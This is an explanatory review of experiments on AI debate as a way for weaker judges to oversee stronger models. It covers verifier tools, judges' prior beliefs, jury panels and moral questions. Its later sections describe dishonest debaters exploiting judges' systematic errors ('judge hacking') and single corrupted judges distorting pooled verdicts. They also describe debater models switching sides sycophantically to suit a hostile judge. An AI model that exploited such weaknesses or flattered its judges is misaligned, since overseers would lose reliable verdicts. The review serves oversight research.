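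Elasky and colleagues offer the most specific account of when debate helps a judge who can see everything. In their May 2026 experiments, a strong model solves a programming problem or a grid puzzle, and a critic (the same model in a second role) says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the exchange. In three of the five pairings of strong model and judge, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. It made no difference in the other two.

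In the three successful pairings, but not the other two, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone was not enough. The judges in the successful pairings also tested what the critic said. If a critic named an input on which a program failed, for example, the judge could work through that input itself. These judges did their own checking in 78–100% of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed.

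The judges in the other two pairings checked less when there was a critic. For one of them, gpt-oss-20B, the rate was 67–82% without a critic and 16–31% with one, when it tended to summarize the disagreement instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues present theirs as a hypothesis. But it raises the possibility that, on harder questions, an expert critic may lead a judge to stop doing checks it is capable of.

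### Why a little checking can hurt

The obvious remedy is to let the judge check the debaters' claims. In 2026 one researcher tried this with three invented worlds, each described in about a page. Two copies of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, read the description and debated questions such as whether a trade blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy. The judge had not read the description, but could ask a checking model whether the text supported a claim. The checking model was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

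The share of debates won by the dishonest side was lowest when the judge could ask either nothing or a great deal:

| Checks allowed | 70-billion-parameter judge | 8-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not run |

With one check, the larger judge went from about 6 wrong verdicts in 318 to about 28, which is probably too large a change to be chance. The smaller judge's rise with one check could be chance. The perfect score with 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, so it is weak evidence.

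About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes began with a wrong answer from the checker. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid and did not mention a dispute, but the checker answered no, and the honest debater lost credit for a claim that was essentially right. A better checker might fix this. It would not help with most of the smaller judge's mistakes, in which the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and concluded from its truth that the debater was right.

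The top row of the table is also surprising, because the larger judge could verify nothing and was still almost always right. Khan and colleagues feared that a liar could invent a whole alternative story in this situation, but the debaters may not have tried to. The judge may also have been able to identify the correct answer from the wording of the two answers, since in the published example the correct one contains specific figures and the wrong one has none.

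### Demonstrability

In 1986, the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis proposed that whether a group member with the right answer can persuade the others depends on whether the answer is demonstrable. *Group Cognition* (Levine and Smith, 2013) summarizes Laughlin and Ellis's four conditions for demonstrability. The group must agree on a verbal or mathematical system for reaching an answer. It must have enough information to work out the answer within that system. At least one member must know the answer and be able and motivated to show it. The other members must be able to recognize a correct answer.

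On problems that clearly meet these conditions, such as algebra, one correct member is usually enough for the group to get the right answer, a pattern called "truth wins". On vocabulary or general knowledge, the correct member tends to need a second person's support. Juries and groups discussing attitudes meet these conditions least, and the larger faction usually prevails.

*Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (Niccum, 2022) recounts a demonstration from the inquiry into the 1986 Challenger disaster. The physicist Richard Feynman clamped a piece of the material used in the booster rockets' seals and put it in a glass of ice water. The material stayed compressed, so the others could see for themselves that the seals would not work in the cold and did not have to decide whether to trust Feynman.

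Written arguments can have the same effect. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave students puzzles such as this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much does the ball cost? Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Each student then read an argument from an earlier participant. Students with a wrong answer who read an argument for the right one switched to it 45% of the time, and nobody with the right answer switched to a wrong one.

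Discussion does not always lead people to the correct answer, even in mathematics. Trouche and colleagues cite an older experiment in which pairs of people solved easy problems together. When the more confident partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs adopted the wrong answer. Confidence also influences people on questions of judgment, such as numerical estimates.

The four conditions account for the debate experiments fairly well. In the story debates, everyone accepts the text as the standard, quotations give the judge information from it, and the debater with the correct answer has a motive to win. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment went wrong most often because this debater argued weakly, usually because it chose poor quotations, so it lacked the ability to demonstrate the answer despite having the motive. In Elasky and colleagues' two unsuccessful pairings, the critic had no better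 grasp of the answer than the judge, and the judge rarely tested the critic's claims. *Acceptance of Uncommon Information into Group Discussion* (1996) describes something close to a quotation tool for people. Groups discussed a set of facts, and some could get written summaries during the discussion. Whether members accepted a fact that was new to them depended partly on access to these summaries and partly on how familiar the topic was.

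Truth should be less likely to win in debate than in group discussion. The students who wrote the mistaken arguments about the bat and ball believed them, whereas a debater on the wrong side argues for the answer it was assigned, and best-of-N sampling makes its case more persuasive. A single judge has no majority to follow, but a view the judge already finds plausible may have a similar influence.

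Carro and colleagues' experiment also included panels of judges who discussed the debate with each other, and the results from panels with similar members contradicted "truth wins". In those panels, minority judges with the correct answer switched to the wrong one more often than minority judges with the wrong answer switched to the correct one, even when the correct judges had been more confident. The effect reversed in diverse panels. Anyone could have settled these factual questions with a good reference book, but the panels had only the transcript. Demonstrability therefore seems to depend on the situation as much as on the question. A fact that an expert could easily prove is not demonstrable to a judge who cannot follow the proof or look it up.

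### A policy question, claim by claim

Suppose two models debate whether a city should stop charging bus fares. The city has 200,000 households, and its buses carry 50 million trips a year. The city and all its figures here are invented.

| Claim | How the judge could settle it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Fares bring in $30 million a year | Quote the transit agency's accounts | Whether that is a lot |
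| Replacing them would cost $150 per household | Compute it from the accounts and the census | Which households would pay |
| Most riders have below-average incomes | Look it up in a rider survey | Whether the survey reached typical riders |
| Ridership rose 30% in another city that dropped fares | Quote that city's report | Whether this city is similar |
| Free buses would add 15 million trips a year | Wait and count them | Everything, at the time of the decision |
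| Helping poor riders matters more than reducing traffic | No source or calculation settles it | The whole claim |

The first four rows resemble the story debates because a debater who invents a figure will lose to one who can produce the real one, as long as the judge trusts the source. Even in these rows, most of what the debaters would want to argue about is in the right-hand column. For example, a debater can easily quote the report from the other city, but the report doesn't cover whether its findings apply to this one.

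Accurate figures can also leave different impressions. One debater says that free buses would cost $30 million every year, and the other says that fares cover only 15% of the agency's $200 million budget. Both statements would pass any check. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues more generally that a protocol can force every report to be accurate and still not control what else the transcript conveys, because the framing of truthful evidence affects how people interpret it. An opponent can supply the missing context, which is an advantage over consultancy, but the judge then has to decide which framing is fairer.

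Now suppose every factual claim is settled, including the forecasts. Free fares would add 15 million trips, and much of the money saved would go to poor people who already ride. Spending the same $30 million on more frequent service would add only 10 million trips but would take more cars off the road. Two judges who accept all of this could still choose differently if one cares more about the riders' budgets and the other about traffic and clean air, and neither would be making a mistake that a better debater could point out.

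In Laughlin and Ellis's terms, the group no longer shares a system for reaching the answer. An economist could supply one by converting saved fares and avoided car journeys into dollars. But the economist would have to decide whether a dollar counts for more when a poor person saves it, and the judges were already disagreeing about that. Richardson and Keil (2022), in *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, warn that without an objective way to evaluate answers, discussion may go on endlessly, or the group may follow a charismatic leader into an illusion of consensus. A persuasive debater could have a similar effect on a judge.

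The quotation rule could even do harm here. The judge can check the cost of free buses in the agency's accounts, but no document the judge could check shows the value to an elderly person of getting out more often. A judge who trusted only verified claims would find the case about the budget stronger than the case about the benefits, even if the benefits mattered more.

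## How judges' prior beliefs affect verdicts on disputed facts

Many judges already have an opinion on a disputed fact, whereas people who judge debates about old science-fiction stories start with almost none. If a judge is confident in the wrong answer, the debater with the correct one has to overcome that belief as well as the opponent. Rahman and colleagues tested this with claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and Carro and colleagues with little-known technologies. Debate helped people on average in both experiments. But neither team compared stronger and weaker debaters, so although the results bear on whether debate can correct mistaken judges, they don't show whether more persuasive debaters would correct more of them.

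### Weighing arguments against a belief

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives a standard for how far a debate should move a judge. Let T mean that one answer is true, F that the other is, and D everything the debaters say. Then

P(T | D) / P(F | D) = [P(T) / P(F)] × [P(D | T) / P(D | F)]

The judge's odds after the debate equal the odds before it, multiplied by the strength of the arguments. Strength means how many times more likely the judge would be to hear these arguments if T were true than if F were.

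Suppose the arguments in a debate favour the truth 4 to 1. A judge who was 90% sure of the wrong answer starts with odds of 1 to 9 on the truth, and the debate raises them to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. A judge who was only 60% sure of the wrong answer starts with odds of 2 to 3, and the debate raises them to 8 to 3, or 73%. The judges reach opposite verdicts because their prior beliefs differ, although both weighed the arguments identically and reasoned soundly.

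| Belief in the truth before the debate | Arguments balanced | 2 to 1 for the truth | 4 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 31% | 53% |
| 40% | 40% | 57% | 73% | 87% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 91% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 97% | 99% |

When the arguments on both sides are equally strong, the judge's verdict follows their prior belief. A judge who initially gives the wrong answer a probability p above 50% will switch only if the arguments favor the right answer by more than p/(1 − p) to 1. That ratio is 1.5 to 1 for a judge who is 60% sure of the wrong answer and 99 to 1 for one who is 99% sure. Judges of the story debates start near 50%, so a slight advantage is enough.

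Accuracy scores don't capture every change in a judge's beliefs. A judge whose confidence in the correct answer rises from 10% to 31% has learned a good deal but still gives the wrong verdict, so the score stays the same. This is one reason researchers also ask judges how confident they are.

The rule also shows why debaters can become more persuasive without verdicts becoming more correct. Suppose the correct debater's case multiplies the odds on the truth by 8 and the opponent's case divides them by 2, for a net strength of 4. If both debaters become twice as convincing, the figures become 16 and 4, and the net strength is still 4. If both sides are equally convincing, the verdict always matches the judge's prior belief. The correct answer would then usually win on questions where most judges start out right and usually lose where most start out wrong. Training on those verdicts would reward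 debaters for agreeing with the judge.

Real judges' prior beliefs may affect how they rate the arguments. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Deans-Browne and Singmann, who found that people's ratings of everyday arguments depend more on their prior beliefs than on the arguments' quality. A judge who is 90% sure of the wrong answer and treats 4-to-1 arguments as 2-to-1 ends up 18% confident in the truth instead of 31%. Some of this discounting is reasonable, since a person with good grounds for a belief has reason to doubt a source that contradicts it. Some arguments also deserve no weight from any judge, such as a bare appeal to expert consensus, which has a strength of 1 because either side can make it.

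### Debates about COVID-19 and climate change

Rahman and colleagues recruited people in the United States who held either mainstream or skeptical beliefs about the topics. Each participant judged several factual claims with the help of debate or consultancy. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played all the AI advisors.

On the COVID-19 claims, human judges were right 70.1% of the time with debate, about 10 percentage points more often than with consultancy. Debate's advantage was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for skeptical ones. Across COVID-19 and climate change, Rahman and colleagues put the advantage at 4–10 points, so it was evidently smaller for climate change.

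The mainstream judges gained more from debate than the skeptical judges because they had done worse with consultancy. Their odds of a correct verdict with consultancy were 0.70 times those of the skeptical judges, compared with a nearly equal 1.10 times with debate. If both groups were right about 70% of the time with debate, the mainstream judges must have been right roughly 55% of the time with consultancy and the skeptical judges roughly 65%. The larger gain is therefore not good evidence that debate works mainly for people who are already on the right side.

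Even that pattern could be due to chance. Each ratio is compatible with no difference between the groups, and the shift from one ratio to the other has a p-value of .13, so chance alone would produce a shift at least that large about 13% of the time. The evidence that debate has an advantage over consultancy is stronger than the evidence for any claim about which group benefits more.

Skeptical judges did as well as mainstream ones, even though Bayes' rule favours judges who start out closer to the truth. The likely reason is that a general attitude to the pandemic is a poor guide to someone's belief about a particular claim. For example, a person who doubts that masks work may readily accept that cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, while a firm believer in masks may resist the claim.

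Rahman and colleagues also had two language models classify the tactics in each conversation. The most common was pointing to conflicting evidence, which both models detected in 67% of debates, compared with 43–56% of consultancies. Attempts to build rapport, encourage empathy or tell stories were rare. Consultants used conflicting evidence more often when defending the correct answer (52–56%) than when defending the wrong one (43–48%). This is consistent with the correct side having better evidence, as in the story debates. But nobody had trained these advisors to win, and rewarding them for winning could change their tactics.

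### Model judges with borrowed beliefs

In a second study, Rahman and colleagues replaced the human judges with GPT-4o and gave it personas, each describing one participant's age, education, political stance and beliefs about the virus's origin, vaccines and masks. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate when the debaters knew the persona, and 77.3% when they did not. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, about the same as people.

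The two persona results give no sign that debaters who knew a judge's beliefs exploited them. However, the debaters on both sides had the same information, and again they had not been trained to use it.

Rahman and colleagues see potential in such judges for supervising advanced AI, but the judges are poor substitutes for people in experiments. After debates, judges with personas agreed with the human verdicts 66.1% of the time, slightly less than GPT-4o without a persona (67.9%). Two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time will agree on about 61% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Most of the 66.1% therefore reflects both being right fairly often, and the personas raised accuracy without making the model err on the same questions as people. In consultancy, however, the personas did bring the model's verdicts closer to people's, raising agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

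### Ten unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues wanted topics on which roughly half of judges would start out wrong. The ten topics they chose include supersonic aircraft, controlled nuclear fusion and images of black holes. For each topic, they wrote a true and a false general belief, and ten pairs of specific statements. Each pair has one true statement and one false statement that fits the false general belief.

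One general question is whether humans have ever built reliable supersonic aircraft, and the matching specific question is what the United States did about supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The correct answer is that it banned such flights, constraining an existing market, rather than that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. In the published debate, the first debater describes Concorde, the British-French jet that entered commercial service in 1976. The second replies, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who is sure that no such aircraft ever flew would find this reply quite strong, while one who has heard of Concorde would give it no weight.

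Each of the 507 participants judged one debate or consultancy. They first chose between the two general beliefs, then chose a specific statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read three rounds of argument by Claude Opus 4.5, which had no information about their beliefs, and answered again. Where the true and false general beliefs were unevenly represented, the researchers randomly removed responses to balance them.

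Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, because 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and only 4 switched the other way. In consultancy, where each person heard from only one consultant, more people changed their answers (34 of 80). But 16 of them switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Average confidence rose by 16 points in consultancy, compared with 10 points in debate.

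The gain from debate has a p-value of .028 after the Holm correction, which raises p-values because researchers who run many tests will find some striking results by luck. Without the correction, the p-value is about .003, meaning that a split as lopsided as 19 to 4 would occur about three times in a thousand if debate had no effect. The correction can also hide real effects in small groups. Among the 45 people with a false general belief, 13 switched to the right answer and 2 to the wrong one, yet the corrected p-value is .163. That result is inconclusive and is not evidence that debate failed for them.

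The 57.6% is also less secure than the rise that led to it. People guessing at random would do at least as well about 9% of the time in a group of 92. Fortunately, two other groups went through the same steps before moving on to a discussion, so their answers after reading the debate can be added in:

| What followed the debate | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
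|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| All three groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 | 25 |

The headline gain of 16 points is the largest of the three groups' gains, and the combined gain is about 10 points. The differences between the groups could be due to chance, but with 324 people, the combined gain and the final accuracy are very unlikely to be. Debate therefore helped these judges, though by less than the headline figure, and they were still wrong about four times in ten.

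Sorting the same 324 people by their general belief shows where the prior mattered:

| General belief | People | Right before | Right after | Mistakes corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 181 | 65% | 70% | 24 of 64 | 14 of 117 |
| False | 143 | 28% | 44% | 34 of 103 | 11 of 40 |

People with a false general belief improved more overall, mainly because they had more mistakes to correct. Debate fixed about a third of the mistakes in each group, but the groups differed more in how often people gave up a right answer. People gave up a right answer 28% of the time when it clashed with their general belief, compared with 12% when it fitted. As Bayes' rule would suggest, a belief is easier to argue away when the person's other views do not support it, even if it is true.

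Carro and colleagues also tried asking people about a different statement on the same topic after the debate, to see whether they had learned something general. Accuracy was 58.4%, nearly the same as on the debated question, which the researchers take to suggest that the benefit carries over. But the difference between the two conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points one way to 13 points the other, so the data are compatible with full transfer or with very little.

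People's answers were somewhat more likely to be wrong when they were less confident. Of the answers they were at least 85% confident in, 75% were correct, but these made up just over a quarter of all answers. People who were less confident before the debate improved by about 4 points more than the rest. Bayes' rule predicts a difference in that direction, but one this small could easily be due to chance.

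### Strong beliefs and weak ones

The two studies answer different questions. Rahman and colleagues chose topics that people had lived through and argued about, and mainly compared debate with consultancy. Carro and colleagues measured each person's beliefs before and after debate, so they could count how many it corrected and how many it damaged. Each person took part in only one debate, which prevented carryover from earlier debates but yielded only one verdict per person.

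The largest difference between judges in the 2026 experiment and people with firm convictions is why they start out wrong. Someone who thinks that nobody has photographed a black hole has probably just missed the news, and has no group to be loyal to and no stock of counterarguments. The facts in the experiment are more obscure than disputed, and the average confidence before the debate was 58 out of 100. (The scale started at "not at all confident", so this is not a 58% probability.) If judges like these are wrong about four times in ten after a debate, people with firm convictions may well be harder to correct.

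Carro and colleagues chose weak beliefs partly because politically divisive topics often lack an agreed answer key. For the same reason, the 2025 study of subjective questions measured persuasiveness rather than correctness. The climate and COVID-19 claims come closer to combining strong beliefs with a usable key. But the general attitudes that defined the two groups predicted accuracy poorly, so the study of these claims does not cleanly test a judge who is nearly certain of a particular falsehood.

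The answer keys differ in quality too. Experts had labelled the COVID-19 claims, while Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements from sources such as NASA and did not have specialists check them. One general belief they labelled true is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, which is true or false depending on what counts as an organ.

### When a debate reinforces the judge's belief

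Language models already knew most of these facts, so Carro and colleagues had to give them false beliefs. The simplest method was to write the belief into the model's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 then behaved very differently from people. Debate moved it further toward the general belief in its instructions, raising its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and lowering it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false. Consultancy moved it away from that belief, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with a true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with a false one.

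The shifts after debate were small but recurred in every panel of model judges the researchers assembled. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with its accuracy under a false belief falling from 16.7% to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy under a false belief instead rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, and its overall accuracy rose by about 10 points. GPT-4o's overall accuracy also rose, by 7 points.

Bayes' rule cannot produce this divergence if both versions of the judge read the arguments in the same way, because the same debate should then move them in the same direction. The model may instead interpret arguments to suit its assigned belief. The design may also contribute, because the researchers required each debater to argue in line with the general belief behind its statement. A model playing someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed might be unsure which statement about 1970s policy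 fits the role, and could learn this from the debate. The researchers also told the judge both to answer authentically from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if the arguments were good enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mixed results may reflect the conflict between these two instructions instead of real changes of belief.

Small open models judged poorly even when they weren't assigned a belief. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, which has four billion parameters, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read a debate.

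Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. That would explain why model judges gained a lot from debates about hidden stories but little here. It would also explain why the human judges improved, since most of them lacked information and had no strong belief to give up.

### Three judges instead of one

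If individual judges are right a little more than half the time, a majority vote among several of them should be right more often. Carro and colleagues tested this after the fact by sorting 216 of their participants into 72 panels of three who had read the same debate. The panels' majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it.

They also tried weighted voting, in which each vote counts in proportion to the judge's confidence. If one judge is 90% confident in the first answer and two others are 40% and 45% confident in the second, the first answer wins by 90 to 85. Accuracy under this rule rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for people in the study. But it beat simple voting by only two panels out of 72, which is far too few to recommend one rule over the other.

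The benefit of voting is about what arithmetic predicts. If each of three independent judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers cases in which all three are right, and the second covers cases in which exactly two are. The sum is 61% when p is 57.6%, and 63% when p is the combined figure of 58.6%. Both are close to the observed 62.5%. The panels therefore show no sign of being more accurate than the cancelling of individual errors would make them, although with 72 panels the true accuracy could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

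The formula also explains why the gain looks larger for panels than for individuals. A majority vote exaggerates its members' tendency to be right or wrong. Before the debate, judges in the main debate group were right 41.3% of the time, so a panel of three would be right only 37% of the time. Raising each judge's accuracy to 57.6% would raise the panel's to 61%, a gain of 24 points instead of 16, even though the effect of debate on each judge is the same.

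A panel can entrench a mistake that most of its members share. When most members had started with a true general belief, the panel's verdict after the debate was correct in 30 of 36 cases. When most had started with a false one, it was correct in 15 of 36, up from 7 before the debate. A majority vote among people who are right less than half the time is right even less often than they are individually, and adding more people like them lowers its accuracy further. Carro and colleagues open their paper with a trial lawyers' maxim that cases are won or lost in jury selection, and these figures support it.

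### Letting the judges talk

Panels could also discuss the debate before deciding. In the human groups, two to four people talked in a chat room for 3–10 minutes with a neutral coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Their average confidence rose from 56 before the debate to 71 at the end. Among people who instead talked with two AI models, each assigned to one of the statements, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference of three people.

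The researchers controlled the prior beliefs of model judges by building panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and giving a bare majority either the true or the false belief. In the panels of three, a judge in the minority changed its answer during the discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority judge changed its answer 53.8% of the time. Requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, and most of the drop occurred in panels where the majority had started with the true belief.

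Minority judges gave way more often when they had the right answer (25.8% of the time) than when they had the wrong one (17.7%). Carro and colleagues see this as a possible challenge to the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also suggest that the instructions may instead have made the false belief stick more firmly than the true one. That explanation is hard to rule out when the beliefs come from a prompt.

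The reverse happened in panels that drew on five different models with varied personas. In diverse panels of seven, minority judges with the wrong answer gave way to the majority 27.8% of the time and those with the right answer 11.1%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven identical models, discussion lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.1%. The difference between diverse and identical panels of three was in the same direction but could be due to chance. Because the diverse panels varied both models and personas, the results don't show which of the two helped.

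Expanding the panels from three judges to seven brought no reliable improvement. The design made this likely, because half of the panels of each size had a majority with a false belief, and judges mostly kept the beliefs they had been assigned. A majority that shared an error could outvote the other judges on a panel of either size.

### The theoretical case for juries

Average accuracy is one argument for using juries in AI debate. Voudouris, Witte and colleagues give another in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). They argue that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce this risk. Carro and colleagues designed their panels partly to test that proposal.

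Systematic errors matter because debaters have some choice over which small step of the argument the judge ends up settling. A judge who is wrong about 1% of such steps would be excellent if the steps came up at random, but a debater who knows which steps the judge gets wrong can steer the debate toward them, and then the 1% may decide most debates. If three such judges make unrelated errors, their majority would be wrong on only about 3 steps in 10,000, which leaves a dishonest debater far fewer errors to exploit. If all three make the same errors, the majority is still wrong on 1% of steps.

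The way a panel combines its judgments can also create a weakness. *RoPoLL*, a theoretical study of panels of language-model judges, shows that one corrupted judge can distort the result without limit under standard ways of pooling scores. A more robust form of averaging can tolerate corruption of up to half the panel. In a simple vote between two answers, each judge's influence is limited to one vote. Weighting votes by confidence weakens that limit, and consultancy raised people's confidence by 16 points without making them any more accurate. A debater rewarded for winning a confidence-weighted vote would have a reason to focus on making one juror very confident rather than on helping two jurors reach the correct answer.

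The experiments do not yet test a jury against a debater of that kind. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for statements the researchers had assigned and knew nothing about the judges. As Carro and colleagues point out, Voudouris and colleagues are concerned with the worst case among all the claims a debater could steer toward. The 62.5%, however, is an average over statements the researchers picked in advance.

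## Debates on moral and opinion questions

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes the dilemma of whether a high-school teacher should ignore a student's cheating in an exam when the student has had a hard time and needs to pass to move up a class. Two debaters can argue this well or badly and a judge can pick a winner, but there is no story or journal article to check the verdict against. Asking whether the more persuasive side is also the correct one requires first saying what a correct verdict would be, and people who have thought about this disagree.

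### What a correct verdict could be

Moral realists think that the question about the teacher has an answer that does not depend on what anyone believes. For them, decoupling means the same as it does for disputed facts, namely that debaters get better at winning while verdicts come no closer to the moral truth. However, they have no answer key with which to measure it. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, distinguish what people consider good from what is good in an objective and universal sense, and they point out that nobody can yet train an AI system on the latter, whether or not it exists.

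Irving and Askell instead suggest that the right answer is the one a person would give with their biases corrected, all the world's knowledge to hand and unlimited time to think, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. This standard makes correctness relative to the judge. After all that thinking, one judge might still favour rules and another mercy, and Irving and Askell expect some such disagreements to last. Under this standard, persuasiveness is decoupled from correctness when a debate leaves judges with verdicts they would give up if they heard more. Researchers could partly test for that by giving judges more time and more arguments. But Irving and Askell also doubt that reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people. If someone would settle on different answers depending on which arguments they heard first, there is no single correct answer to compare their verdict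 with.

Other philosophers hold that a moral verdict is correct if a fair process produced it. John Rawls gave the example of gambling, where any resulting distribution of money is fair if the bets are fair and nobody cheats. On this view, a debater can win wrongly only by exploiting something unfair in the process. Irving and Askell mention a related possibility, that the correct answer may depend on the community. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. The right amount may be at least half in one community and something else in another, and a researcher could learn it by asking members what the second player should return.

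Moral questions may also lack a standard of correctness separate from persuasiveness. If the correct answer is whatever a fair procedure produces, and the debate is that procedure, then the winning answer is correct by definition. Expressivists reach a similar conclusion because they think "the teacher should report it" expresses an attitude and does not describe a fact, so a debater who changes the judge's attitude has not made it more or less accurate. On any of these views, the factual claims in a moral argument can still be false, and a debater could win by inventing a school rule.

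Carro and colleagues avoid the dispute by asking what the debater believes, though they do not think a model's belief in an answer makes it correct. Earlier experiments treated a debater as lying whenever it defended the answer that the key marked wrong, but a debater that sincerely believed that answer might defend it as well as its opponent defended the right one. By Carro and colleagues' standard, decoupling means winning with positions the debater does not hold. Because this standard tests sincerity, a sincere debater with terrible values would pass.

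### Finding out what a model believes

Carro and colleagues started with 300 questions. Two hundred came from MoralChoice, a collection of clear and ambiguous moral scenarios; 50 came from a set of dilemmas used in cognitive science; and 50 came from a set of contentious opinion questions. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all well behind today's best) each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any question on which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145.

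They also measured how much each model's answers varied when they repeated a question six times. The measure is entropy,

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the six answers that fall into category k: one option, the other, or a refusal to choose. H is 0 if all six answers agree and about 1.10 if they are spread evenly. A single stray answer out of six gives 0.45. GPT-4o's average was 0.012 and its highest value was 0.45, which is what one stray answer on each of just four questions would produce. The other models were about as steady.

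Giving a steady answer is not quite the same as holding a belief, and Carro and colleagues call their method of measuring belief relatively weak. A belief measured beforehand may also change once the debate begins. In human debating competitions, speakers who learn which side they must defend become more likely to believe factual claims that support it. If something similar happens in models, their earlier answers no longer reflect what they believe during the debate.

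The filter probably also favored easier questions, since it kept those on which four models never wavered. The published examples include a judge who is offered a bribe, a personal trainer who could invent some certifications, and a shopper who could mock a stranger's height to amuse friends. Few people would call these open questions. The teacher's dilemma is harder, but for much of the set, ordinary morality may serve as an informal answer key.

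### Debating before an imaginary judge

For each question, Carro and colleagues wrote a description of a judge who would probably disagree with the model. In their main example, the model ranks duty above retribution, so they described a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. Before each consultancy and each sequential debate (where the debaters take turns), they asked a model to choose which side to defend in front of this judge. In a debate, its opponent defended the other side.

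They also ran simultaneous debates, as Khan and colleagues had done. In these debates, every model argued both sides of every question against every other model. Debates had three rounds, with about 200 words per turn.

The debaters wrote for a judge character, but the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not play that character. It was a weaker model and was instructed to stay analytical and objective.

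Models rarely argued against their measured beliefs when the prompt did not describe the judge, but often did when it described a judge hostile to those beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini switched sides more in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more in debate. Carro and colleagues interpret the switching as sycophancy. That seems a little harsh, since the models were prompted to convince the judge and win, and choosing the easier side serves that goal. But the switching does reveal a problem with the original 2018 debate rules, which let debaters choose their own answers. If both debaters know what the judge likes, they may choose the same answer, leaving nobody to argue against it.

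### Better arguments on the losing side

Carro and colleagues tested whether sincerity helps by giving each model two ratings, one for debates in which it argued for its own belief and one for debates in which it argued against that belief. Khan and colleagues used the same method for correct and incorrect answers. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed. Consultants also won more often when they argued for positions they believed.

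In the story debates, more persuasive debaters had a wider gap between their two ratings, but the debates on moral and opinion questions showed no similar pattern. In the sequential debates, the gap was fairly small for o3, by far the strongest debater, and also for Gemini, one of the weakest. Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well as o3 when it argued for its beliefs, but fell behind because it did much worse when it argued against them. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect that making debaters more persuasive would increase the advantage of arguing for what they believe.

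Carro and colleagues then had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of individual arguments. The same model wrote both arguments in a pair, on the same question, one for the side it believed and one for the other side. GPT-5-chat was not told which was which. It tended to rate the argument against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though that side lost more often in the debates.

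Speaking second also helped in sequential debates. Each pair of models held 290 of these, so without bias the second speaker would have won about 145, and rarely more than about 162. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more than chance would explain. The second speaker can answer the opponent's latest argument within the same round and also has the last word. Speaking second doesn't make a position morally better, so this advantage is unrelated to correctness on any of the accounts above. Simultaneous rounds avoid the problem, which is why Carro and colleagues used only those in their 2026 experiment.

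Finally, the judge was very consistent about which side it picked, whoever was arguing. The last column below shows the average majority expected if the judge had flipped a coin each time. It is above 50% because coin flips seldom split exactly evenly.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Average share for the side picked more often | Expected from coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
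| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

In the simultaneous debates, the same debaters argued each side equally often, so each side would have won half the time if the debaters' skill had decided every verdict. The position being defended evidently mattered much more than the debater's skill.

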